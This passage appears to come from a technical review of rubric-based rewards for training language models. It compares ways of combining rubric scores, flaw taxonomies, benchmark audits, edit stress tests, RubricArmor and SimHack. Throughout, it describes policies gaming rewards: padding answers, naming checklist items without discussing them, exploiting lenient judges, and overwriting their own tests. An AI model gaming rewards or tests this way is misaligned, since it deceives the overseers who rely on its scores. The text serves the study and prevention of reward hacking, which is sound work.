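Partial credit within groups of criteria worked just as well as strict all-or-nothing credit, although compensation would seem to call for the strict version. A single score from 1 to 10, which lets the judge trade one criterion against another, also worked just as well. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule, but the evidence is against scoring each criterion alone and adding the results.

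Strict groups also have drawbacks. If a judge misses 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, an answer that meets all eight criteria in a group passes that group only 66% of the time. With all criteria in one group, every rollout got the same reward in about two thirds of the rollout groups, so the policy learned nothing from them.

The variants meant to change only the aggregation also changed the judge's task. In some, the judge read a group of criteria and returned one verdict, and in others it read the whole list and returned one score, so its mistakes may have changed too. Collecting separate verdicts as before and combining them in code would isolate the effect of aggregation, but the study doesn't include that test.

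Judge errors did grow under the sum. In the untrained model's answers, 27.5% of all the physician criteria were accepted by Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, but rejected or marked unmet by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That share was 44% to 46% in the trained policies' answers. Appropriateness also fell much less under Doubao-lite's grading, by 8.2 points. Under a third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and the estimated benefit of grouping the original criteria was 7.9 points, close to the estimate from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

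In a repeat of the runs with a checkpoint every 50 steps, appropriateness under the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and ended at 23.8, so more than 60% of the loss happened in the first sixth of training. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but fell to 35.3 by the end. A team that expects quality to rise for a few hundred steps before it falls, as in the runs with two judges, could start checking too late and miss this decline.

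### The sum or the missing criteria?

In its summary of the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, Scale Labs says that strong verification does not prevent reward hacking when the rubric leaves "important failure modes unspecified". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation for the reversal, but one of its own experiments supports it. In that experiment, the researchers still summed the verdicts but added one criterion to every rubric, which asked that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

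| Appropriateness | Weighted sum | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion gained 8.2 points when the verdicts were summed, and grouping the original criteria gained 8.9. Combining the added criterion with ProRubric gained 17.1, about the sum of the two separate gains. In this setting, omitting the criterion and summing the verdicts therefore seem to be separate causes of the loss, similar in size. Another 10 or 11 points of the loss remain unexplained.

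This comparison probably makes the added criterion look better than it is. The criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, and it made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight, depending on the number of groups. The training judge also applied it poorly, mostly marking down answers that contained more material. ProRubric's failure clauses also confound the comparison, because they add requirements that the original rubric lacked. Grouping the criteria in their original wording is the fairer test of aggregation, and it worked well in medicine and dialogue but recovered little in science.

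The formulas show why both causes can operate together. An answer that earns credit for every criterion gets the full reward under a sum and under a group rule, even if it buries the urgent advice under pages that no criterion forbids, so changing the aggregation can't lower its reward. But these policies are far from meeting every criterion, and until they do, the aggregation determines which criteria they learn to meet first. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same sum throughout, so their evidence can't separate the two causes.

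In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that aggregation had little effect on how often a rubric picked the better of two existing answers. They kept the criteria fixed and compared flat and tree-shaped scoring with two ways of setting the weights. The alternatives changed accuracy by between −1.67 and +0.27 points from a baseline of about 73%. In training, however, the policy produces new answers and drifts towards the ones that a formula scores too highly, so two formulas that agree on most ordinary pairs can still train very different policies.

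### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria should count only if another one holds. Credit for using evidence means little if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it false credit propagation when a reward counts such a criterion even though its condition isn't met. This can happen even if every verdict is correct.

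Their remedy, GEAR, links each criterion to the criteria it depends on. With $s_i$ for the judge's score on criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

$$q_i = s_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where the product runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply at all without its condition. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

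Suppose the chest rubric marks the call as a strong prerequisite for the warning signs and the medicines. Answer C then keeps a fifth of its 5 points for those two criteria, and its reward falls from 0.6 to 0.2. B still earns 0.5. Unlike the groupings above, this rule puts B ahead of C, because it reduces C's credit for those two criteria without making B's credit for the call depend on them.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, with three runs per method, and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks. GEAR raised the score from the flat sum's 66.4 to 72.6 for the smaller policy, and from 66.6 to 73.9 for the larger one. Hard gating, which removes all credit when a condition fails, scored about 64 with both policies. On medical prompts, a graph with randomly rewired links also scored slightly below the flat sum,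 so the gain depends on having the right dependencies.

The study measured leakage, the average share of the rubric's positive weight that a criterion contributes even though its condition fails. Leakage was 0.0922 under the flat sum, 0.0032 under GEAR and zero under hard gating. But in cases that people had labelled, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit for criteria whose conditions held, while GEAR kept 65%. When verdicts are noisy, one wrong rejection can cancel several correct credits, which probably explains why hard gating scored worst.

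To test whether better wording would give the same gain, the researchers wrote each condition into the criterion that depends on it and kept the flat sum. This raised the score, averaged over both policies, from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR reached 73.3. A little over half of GEAR's gain came from stating the conditions, and the rest from the new formula. This fits the medical experiments, where rewording and aggregation each helped. GEAR's evaluations mostly used rubrics too, although people who compared matched answers blind preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs where they had a preference. That comparison measured how well answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether a medical or legal expert would find them correct.

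### Why nominal weights mislead

A criterion's weight is not its actual influence on the reward, partly because judges recognize some criteria more reliably than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* writes the judge's score on criterion $k$ as

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if not, $a_k$ is the average score when it doesn't, and $\varepsilon_k$ is what remains. The reward gain $\Delta_k$ is the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. Really meeting the criterion therefore adds $w_k\Delta_k$ to the expected sum instead of $w_k$.

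With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the share of met criteria that the judge credits minus the share of unmet ones that it also credits. In this invented case, a judge often accepts one warning sign where the rubric asks for two:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited when met | Credited when unmet | Gain | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 4 | 97% | 2% | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Signs | 3 | 95% | 55% | 0.40 | 1.2 |
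| Medicines | 2 | 97% | 2% | 0.95 | 1.9 |

Actually naming two signs now receives a lower reward than suggesting a list of medicines, although under the rubric it should receive a higher one. Differences of this size are realistic. With Mistral-7B as the judge, yes-or-no verdicts on the labelled dataset PointRubric had an average gain of 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

The effect on rankings follows from comparing two answers, $i$ and $j$, where $i$ meets more of the $K$ equally weighted criteria. The difference in their rewards has three parts:

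$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{B} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{E}$$

Here $S$ is the number of criteria an answer meets and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. $B$ favours the better answer whenever the average gain is positive. $G$ favours whichever answer meets the criteria with large gains, and $E$ is noise. Suppose three criteria have gains of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40. An answer that meets the two low-gain criteria should beat one that meets only the high-gain criterion, but $B$ is 0.194 and $G$ is −0.244, so the worse answer is expected to score higher. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when $G$ was positive and 86.44% when it was negative.

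The researchers rescaled the scores so that every criterion had a gain of 1, using the true labels, which a training run would not have. This lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26% on PointRubric, and from 14.87% to 12.39% on a harder dataset. Rescaling removes $G$, but it also divides each criterion's noise by its gain. For a gain of 0.40, this multiplies the noise by 2.5, so the criteria that the judge recognizes least reliably add the most noise.

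These figures are for continuous scores, the judge's log-odds of "yes" over "no". With yes-or-no verdicts, which most rubric training uses, rescaling changed the result by less than one point. The researchers' remedy, also for continuous scores, estimates a typical low and a typical high score within each rollout group and clips scores outside that range. Clipping raised the PointRubric figure to 77.22%. In training with three seeds, clipped scores raised a policy's WritingBench score from 43.32 to 52.24, while unclipped scores raised it to 45.83.

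The study also found that the benchmark's official importance weights did not consistently improve accuracy over equal weights. They lowered it in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. This is weak evidence about whether importance weights produce better answers, because the study defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer meets. Under that definition, ranking an answer that meets one essential criterion above an answer that meets two minor ones is an error.

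### Weighting the criteria that vary

A criterion's influence also depends on the policy, because a criterion that every sampled answer meets, or that none meets, cancels out of the advantages. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often this happens with two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every sampled answer, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. About half of the highest-weight criteria gave no signal, and the human-assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied.

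The POW3R method calculates the standard deviation of each criterion's verdicts and compares it with the average for the same category of criteria, such as accuracy or style. It then raises or lowers the criterion's weight accordingly, within limits and with smoothing over time. Each category keeps its share of the reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a related but more radical method, DIVA, which ignores the human weights and weights criteria only by the variance of their verdicts.

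Tyagi and colleagues emphasize that the static sum gives 45% to 51% of the weight within categories to criteria without a signal. But in a rubric with only one category, that weight does no harm by itself, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes any common scale. POW3R's effect then comes from changing the balance among the criteria that do vary, which can work against an essential criterion. Suppose one answer in eight recommends the call, which has a weight of 4, and four in eight name the warning signs, which have a weight of 3. The standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.50. At full strength, without limits or smoothing, POW3R would change the weights to about 3.3 for the call and 3.7 for the signs.

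In the tests published with the method, which covered three policies on each of two datasets, POW3R beat simpler rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The comparisons used the average rubric reward and the share of answers that met every required criterion. The evaluation judge was a larger model from the same family as the training judge and used the same kind of rubric, so the evaluation could have missed undeserved credit.

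*Rubric Dropout* also ran POW3R on its medical prompts, with the published default settings. POW3R's average reference score late in training was 27.0%, the lowest of any run in that comparison, against 28.2% for ordinary training. Its overclaim fraction was the highest, at 42.2% against 40.4%. Their best checkpoints scored almost the same, at 31.0% and 31.2%, so POW3R did worse only after the peak. The researchers suggest that weighting by variance concentrates pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

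The mechanism is plausible, since a new trick appears in some answers before it appears in all of them, and scores on its criterion vary most in between. But the evidence for it is thin, because each method had one run, and two runs of one dropout setting in the same study differed by more than the 1.2 points that separate POW3R from ordinary training. The two papers share two authors and an employer, so rivalry between teams is unlikely to explain the poor result. Their findings are compatible because POW3R can speed up learning on a rubric without making the rubric or its judge harder to exploit.

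### Measuring misplaced weight during a run

If a team saves the verdict on each criterion, it can calculate how much of the reward's variation within a rollout group comes from each one:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

where $c_k$ is the part of the reward that criterion $k$ contributed. The shares add up to 1. In the original chest example they are 35% for the call, 33% for the signs, 22% for the medicines and 10% for the driving criterion, against nominal weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The differences look small, but the signs and the medicines always appear together in that group, so the pair accounts for 54% of the variation. A team could average the shares by kind of criterion and watch for essential criteria losing influence. *Focal Reward* (2026) makes a similar comparison between each criterion's weight and its remaining headroom, meaning how much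 room the policy still has to improve on it.

The team can count compensation more directly by checking, for every pair of answers in which only one meets an essential criterion, whether the other got the higher reward. In the chest group, four pairs differ on the call, and in one of them, B against C, the answer without the call got the higher reward. This check needs labels for the essential criteria but no further queries to the judge. The leakage measure of Lv and colleagues also uses stored scores, once someone has mapped the dependencies, and their whole adjustment takes about 4 milliseconds per answer. None of these studies tested whether such counts work as alarms during a training run.

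Estimating reward gains requires a reference judge or human labels. Most criteria apply to only one prompt, so a team would have to pool similar criteria, such as all those that require several items. With 100 met and 100 unmet criteria, and the error rates assumed above for the warning signs, the estimated gain of 0.40 would have a standard error of about 0.05.

All these measures assume that the rubric's weights are right. To test that assumption, a team has to compare the rubric's rankings with preferences or outcomes that don't come from the rubric. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, does this to correct weights assigned by a teacher model, which can overemphasize secondary behaviours. It searches for the weights whose scores most often rank two attempts in the same order as their recorded outcomes. Medical answers have no such outcomes, but a set of physician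 criteria kept out of training can serve the same purpose. Because appropriateness fell so early, the first checks should come within the first 50 steps. At the prices and token counts assumed earlier, grading 300 answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $7 per check.

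## Tests of a rubric before it is trained on

When quality falls as early as it did in the medical runs, even the first check during training may come too late, so it helps to test the rubric before training. Such a test can use only the rubric, the judge and existing answers. It can show what the reward favors, but it is harder to predict how far a policy will follow that incentive.

### Eight kinds of flaw

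The most direct test is to read the rubric and look for known defects. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) provides a taxonomy of them. Three experts annotated 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some generated by models. GPT-5.2 proposed an initial set of categories from the experts' critiques, and the experts revised it over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of flaw.

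| Flaw | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses evaluative words without saying what would satisfy them | Ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one item with no partial credit | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a factual check without supplying the facts | Ten points for the correct totals of 30 invoices, with no list of totals |
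| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing, or is needlessly strict | Points for five academic citations in a haiku |
| Missing criteria | Omits something the prompt requires | The prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Hackable | Gives top marks for padding | Five points for ten pros and five for ten cons, relevant or not |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores | A database query earns its points for being helpful and polite |
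| Redundant | Rewards the same property more than once | Separate points for clear writing, clear prose and being easy to understand |

Some of these flaws match failures seen in training. Missing criteria make a rubric under-specified, and non-atomic criteria can lead a judge to give partial credit for a compound requirement, the most common judge mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

In the final round of annotation, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of labels. Their average kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. Qi and colleagues then tested automatic checks on 50 rubrics. In one check, GPT-5.2 used the taxonomy to label each rubric. The others were statistics, such as how often different models preferred the same answer when using the same rubric. The table gives each check's F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws it found with the share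 of its flags that were right.

| Flaw | Kappa between experts | F1, GPT-5.2 | F1, best statistical check | F1, flagging every rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Non-atomic | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Hackable | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
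| Low signal | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Redundant | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The last column is estimated from how often the experts found each flaw. By this estimate, the best result, 0.86 for subjective language, is hardly better than flagging every rubric, because most rubrics have that flaw. The statistical checks add little for most flaws, even though the researchers chose each threshold to maximize the score on these same 50 rubrics. GPT-5.2 adds information about misaligned, missing, low-signal and redundant criteria, but it flagged none of the hackable rubrics, which are the ones a training team most needs to find. Only about four rubrics had this flaw, so the estimate is rough. All of them were model-generated, as most training rubrics are.

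The eight categories don't cover weights. A later version of the paper by Qi and colleagues adds a category for them and tests the taxonomy by planting one flaw at a time in expert-written rubrics. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the planted flaw 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked directly and 12.5% for guessing. Changing only the weights left 16 of the 17 measurements unchanged, so the researchers checked weights separately by comparing them with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 human-written rubrics that allowed this comparison, criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to have higher weights.

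There is little evidence that these flaws predict what happens in training. On two of the collections, rubrics with more flaws were more likely to make the judge disagree with human preferences, but the correlation was only 0.16, accounting for less than 3% of the variation. The later version proposes training policies on clean and damaged rubrics as the next experiment. A flaw by this definition may not always make training worse. Grouping medical criteria so that all of them must hold makes a rubric non-atomic, yet policies trained on the grouped criteria were better than those trained on the separate criteria.

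### An audit of medical benchmarks

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the taxonomy to three medical benchmarks. The main one was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid and 29.6% as non-atomic. It also flagged 97.7% of the conversations as lacking a criterion that the prompt called for.

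These rates depend on which model does the flagging. Across five models, the share of items flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share flagged as low-signal from 12.4% to 89.7%. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the flaw. When models graded answers against the same criteria, their kappas were 0.74 to 0.88, so they agree far more when applying a rubric than when identifying its flaws. A majority vote of the five models flagged 55.9% of items as misaligned or rigid and 11.3% as non-atomic, and still found a missing criterion in 89.1% of conversations.

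Dixit and Hosseini tested whether bundled criteria affect scores by splitting them and grading the same answers again. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for at least one of three pieces of advice. An answer with one of them earns 6 points before the split and 2 afterwards. If the criterion instead requires all three, an answer with two earns nothing before the split and 4 points afterwards. Splitting a penalty has the opposite effects on the score.

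Splitting bundled "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points in the conversations that contained them, while splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. If the grader had simply become stricter, scores would have fallen in both cases. Splitting every bundle lowered six models' average scores over all conversations by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking.

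The stable ranking is less reassuring for training, because GRPO compares answers to one prompt from one policy, and a single criterion can decide their order. The audit included no training, and bundling was the only flaw whose effect on scores it measured. A changed score also doesn't mean the original criterion was wrong, because a physician may have meant that any one of the three pieces of advice is enough.

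### Editing an answer and measuring the reward

Another kind of test checks the rubric and its judge together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited each answer in one known way, and recorded how the reward changed. Whoever designs the edit knows, independently of the reward, whether it improves the answer, and training logs lack this kind of information.

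One edit names a concrete item from the checklist without discussing it. Another recommends a high-risk test that the patient doesn't need, and a third deletes the most important recommendation. As a control, the researchers reworded each answer without changing its meaning. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, next to the appropriateness scores given earlier for the policies trained on each reward.

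| Reward | Name an item | Add a needless test | Delete the key advice | Paraphrase | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +7.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, added criterion | +3.0 | −4.6 | −0.5 | +1.7 | 34.2 |
| Groups, original wording | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.1 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | +1.8 | −2.7 | −1.1 | +1.5 | 36.3 |
| One overall score | +1.4 | −4.5 | −1.2 | +1.0 | 36.7 |
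| ProRubric | +2.2 | −5.8 | −2.2 | +1.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, added criterion | −3.9 | −9.4 | −0.2 | +1.1 | 43.1 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for a harmless paraphrase. Naming only the general topic changed it by −0.4. The needless test did not lower the reward because no criterion forbids it. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by less than a point, so an answer that loses its main recommendation but gains a medical term should score higher than the original.

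The score fell surprisingly little after the deletion, even for a rubric with about 30 criteria. Perhaps the rest of the answer often implied the missing advice and the judge gave credit for it anyway, a mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found to be common. ProRubric has the same weakness. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points, although ProRubric's failure clauses are meant to penalize a missed decision.

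The table also gives a rough check on whether the rubric test predicts the result of training. Across the seven rewards, the rank correlation between the score given for a needless test and later appropriateness is about −0.8. The correlation is about −0.7 for naming an item and close to zero for deleting the key advice. Most of this pattern comes from the best and worst rewards. The other five produced policies within 2.6 points of each other, no more than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. The rubric test therefore identified the reward that did the most damage but could not rank the moderate ones.

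This is one of the cheapest checks. Grading 300 answers, each in its original form and six edited versions, takes 2,100 calls, or about $2 with GPT-4o-mini at the prices and token counts assumed earlier. Writing the edits costs extra. The main limit is that the test covers only the edits someone thought to try.

### Why some domains get worse and others improve

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the same method to investigate why rubric training does more harm in some domains than in others. For this comparison, it defined appropriateness as the average score on four criteria that apply to any domain: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers that policies trained with the weighted sum gave to 200 prompts per domain. The researchers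 also added correct and relevant but unrequested material to the untrained model's answers.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness after training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to how the policy can earn reward. In medicine, it can gain points both by naming things and by adding real content, and the harm is greatest there. Science criteria require things like a specific derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 answers. In science, the policy therefore has to add real content, which still makes its answers less focused.

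This fits medicine well but does not explain the full ordering of the domains. Adding substance raises the score more in writing than in science. It also lowered the share of writing answers that passed the criterion on unhelpful material by 37.5 points, the largest fall in any domain. From these numbers alone, one would expect writing policies to get worse, but they improved, while science policies got worse.

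The paper leaves this open. It suggests that writing policies may weave new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but a follow-up test provides little support for this. When the added material was about the same length, both placements received almost the same reward in medicine (41.4 points at the end, 40.3 woven in) and science (19.5 and 18.4). The comparison in writing was less clear because the woven-in versions were longer. Another possibility is that the model had more room to improve in writing, so training could add content without lowering appropriateness. The untrained model's appropriateness was lowest there, at 38.9 compared with 45.6 to 52.2 elsewhere.

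The domains differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks. Science rubrics have about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32, all with positive weights. With only four domains, the study can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the number of criteria and their weights.

The size of the loss in science also depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured the trained science policy in the rubric-free comparison, although almost none of the answers it preferred passed the criterion on unhelpful material. That criterion is a quarter of the appropriateness score. Its pass rate fell by 35 to 36 points on these prompts, which accounts for about 9 of the 12 to 13 points the score lost. A reader who values completeness more than focus could reasonably call this change an improvement.

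### Repeating the edits during training

A test on the untrained model's answers can become outdated as training changes the policy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, apply controlled edits to a policy's outputs during training. They treat reward hacking in reinforcement learning and the gaming of language-model judges as the same problem, in which a system exploits weaknesses in its evaluator instead of improving at the task.

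During rubric-based training, a team could edit a sample of the policy's current answers at each checkpoint. If changing the formatting or naming a checklist item without addressing it raises the reward, the policy still has something to exploit. The effect may shrink at later checkpoints because the policy is already exploiting the flaw. Once every answer names all the checklist items, naming one again earns nothing. The team should therefore also try removing the suspect material. If the reward falls sharply but readers think the answer is no worse, the policy is earning points for padding.

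### Attacking the rubric and repairing it

The edits described so far come from a list that researchers drew up in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a language model look for new ways to exploit each rubric and then fix the rubric before training. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
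2. The verifier, which plays the part of the training judge, grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge confirms that the defect is present and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

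The loop stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France requires only that the answer name Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a criterion for the location. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without stating it, so a wrong definition passes. The repair adds the correct definition to the criterion.

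Yang and colleagues tested whether the rubrics gave the better of two existing answers the higher score, counting ties as half correct. RubricArmor's average accuracy over nine test sets was 77.09%, against 70.11% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly from the prompt. The best competing method, the refinement procedure from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 73.97%. Writing answers without trying to exploit the rubric gave 72.80%, and looking for weaknesses without writing answers gave 71.69%, so most of the gain came from combining the two. In reinforcement learning with three policies, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

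Accuracy on existing pairs is weaker evidence than the results of training, as in the comparison of aggregation formulas. The main experiments also use Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for every role except the verifier, so the attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer are all likely to miss a defect that this model can't recognize. An attack counts only if the answer gets full marks, so the loop can find missing or vague criteria but not compensation. Answer C in the chest-pain example, with its reward of 0.6, would not qualify as an attack.

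### Predicting onset from the whole training recipe

Even a precise description of a rubric's weaknesses is not enough to predict when a policy will start to exploit them. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this from the full training recipe, meaning the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

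The study covers programming tasks with two known loopholes, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Its 325 training runs took about 9,000 GPU hours. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean that hacking took off earlier. Changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt could greatly shift when it took off, and the timing also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

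SimHack doesn't simulate the network itself. For each prompt, it keeps the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it samples answers from these probabilities and updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ holds the probabilities for all prompts and $B_t$ the sampled behaviours. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. The simulator learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a few completed runs. (The full version applies the update to the logits, the scores from which the probabilities are calculated.)

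In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the onset of hacking for eight unseen recipes with the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. The rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the same training tasks, which let the model train 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

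These experiments did not use rubric rewards. SimHack needs a detector that labels each answer as a hack or not, which is feasible when a program overwrites its own tests. A medical answer can deserve some of its points and get others through padding or a lenient judge, so a team would first have to decide how much undeserved credit makes an answer a hack. The team would also need a reference judge to label answers from completed runs on the same pool of prompts, and that judge's errors would carry over into the predictions. A threshold of half the answers may also be reached too late if quality falls within the first 50 steps, as it did in the medical runs. Runs in which researchers plant a bias in the judge are closer to SimHack's setting, because the researchers know in advance which behaviour to count.

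## Experiments that change the rubric during training

A rubric that passes every check before training can still fail later, because it stays fixed while the policy changes. Researchers have tried changing the rubric during training by dropping criteria at random, adding new ones or rewriting old ones. The results also give some evidence about why fixed rubrics fail.

### Saturated rubrics and stale rubrics

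A saturated rubric gives no training signal. If all four sampled answers to the chest-pain question earn a reward of 1.0, the group's mean is also 1.0 and every advantage is 0 / (0 + 0.0001) = 0. Even if one of the four puts the advice to call emergency services after two pages of background, the update does nothing to discourage it.

A stale rubric still gives a signal, but it lacks criteria for faults that the policy has developed during training. In this invented group of four answers, two now recommend a herbal remedy, and the other two leave out the list of medicines.

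| Answers | Original reward | Advantage | Reward with a new criterion | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete answers that add a herbal remedy | 1.0 | +1 | 0.71 | −1 |
| Two answers without the list of medicines | 0.8 | −1 | 0.86 | +1 |

Under the original rubric, training makes the herbal remedy more likely. Adding a criterion with a weight of −4 for unproven remedies reverses all four advantages.

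A stale rubric is also under-specified, but omitting a fault does little harm until training makes that fault common. If the fault was foreseeable, a better initial rubric would have been enough. Otherwise, someone has to update the rubric during the run.

### How often groups lose their signal

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured saturation in a run where one 8-billion-parameter model served as both the policy and the rubric writer. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge read each rubric and gave every answer a single score. Of 32,653 rollout groups, 24.5% had no variation in reward and so provided no training signal, mostly because all the answers scored well. Every answer scored 0.8 or above in 95.5% of these groups, and 0.2 or below in only 2.2%.

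High scores were common throughout the run, however. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, which implies that the same was true of about 69% of the groups whose scores varied. The share of groups without variation did not grow either (24.2% around step 50 and 22.4% around step 700), although the average spread within groups narrowed from 0.073 to 0.064. The researchers conclude that the policy had become too good for its rubrics, but a small judge model that scores generously could produce the same numbers from the start.

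*RARE*, the study of video scripts, provides better evidence of growth over time. It recorded when all eight sampled scripts first received full credit on each of the original criteria. The cumulative share of criteria that had reached this point rose throughout training, and faster towards the end.

Equal rewards can also mean that the answers are nearly identical, so no rubric could usefully rank them. RACE, a method from Chen and colleagues, checks for this by counting repeated three-word sequences and comparing the answers' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning. If the answers differ but their rewards barely do, RACE leaves the group out of the policy update and uses it to train the rubric writer. It switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer when saturated groups become frequent.

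RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, most of them with known answers, compared with 71.3 for a method that alternated between the two kinds of training on a fixed schedule. Without the filter on policy updates, the average fell to 70.8. A variant that removed only the groups with exactly equal rewards scored 70.9, as expected, since those groups have zero advantages anyway. The filter probably helps by removing near-ties, whose tiny differences would otherwise be magnified by division by the standard deviation. The gains are small, and the researchers took the baseline scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning the methods.

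RACE mainly addresses saturation. It rewards the rubric writer when a new rubric widens the gap between the answers the old rubric scored highest and lowest. If the old rubric scored the herbal-remedy answer higher, the rubric writer learns to write rubrics that favour that answer even more.

### Separating answers with equal totals

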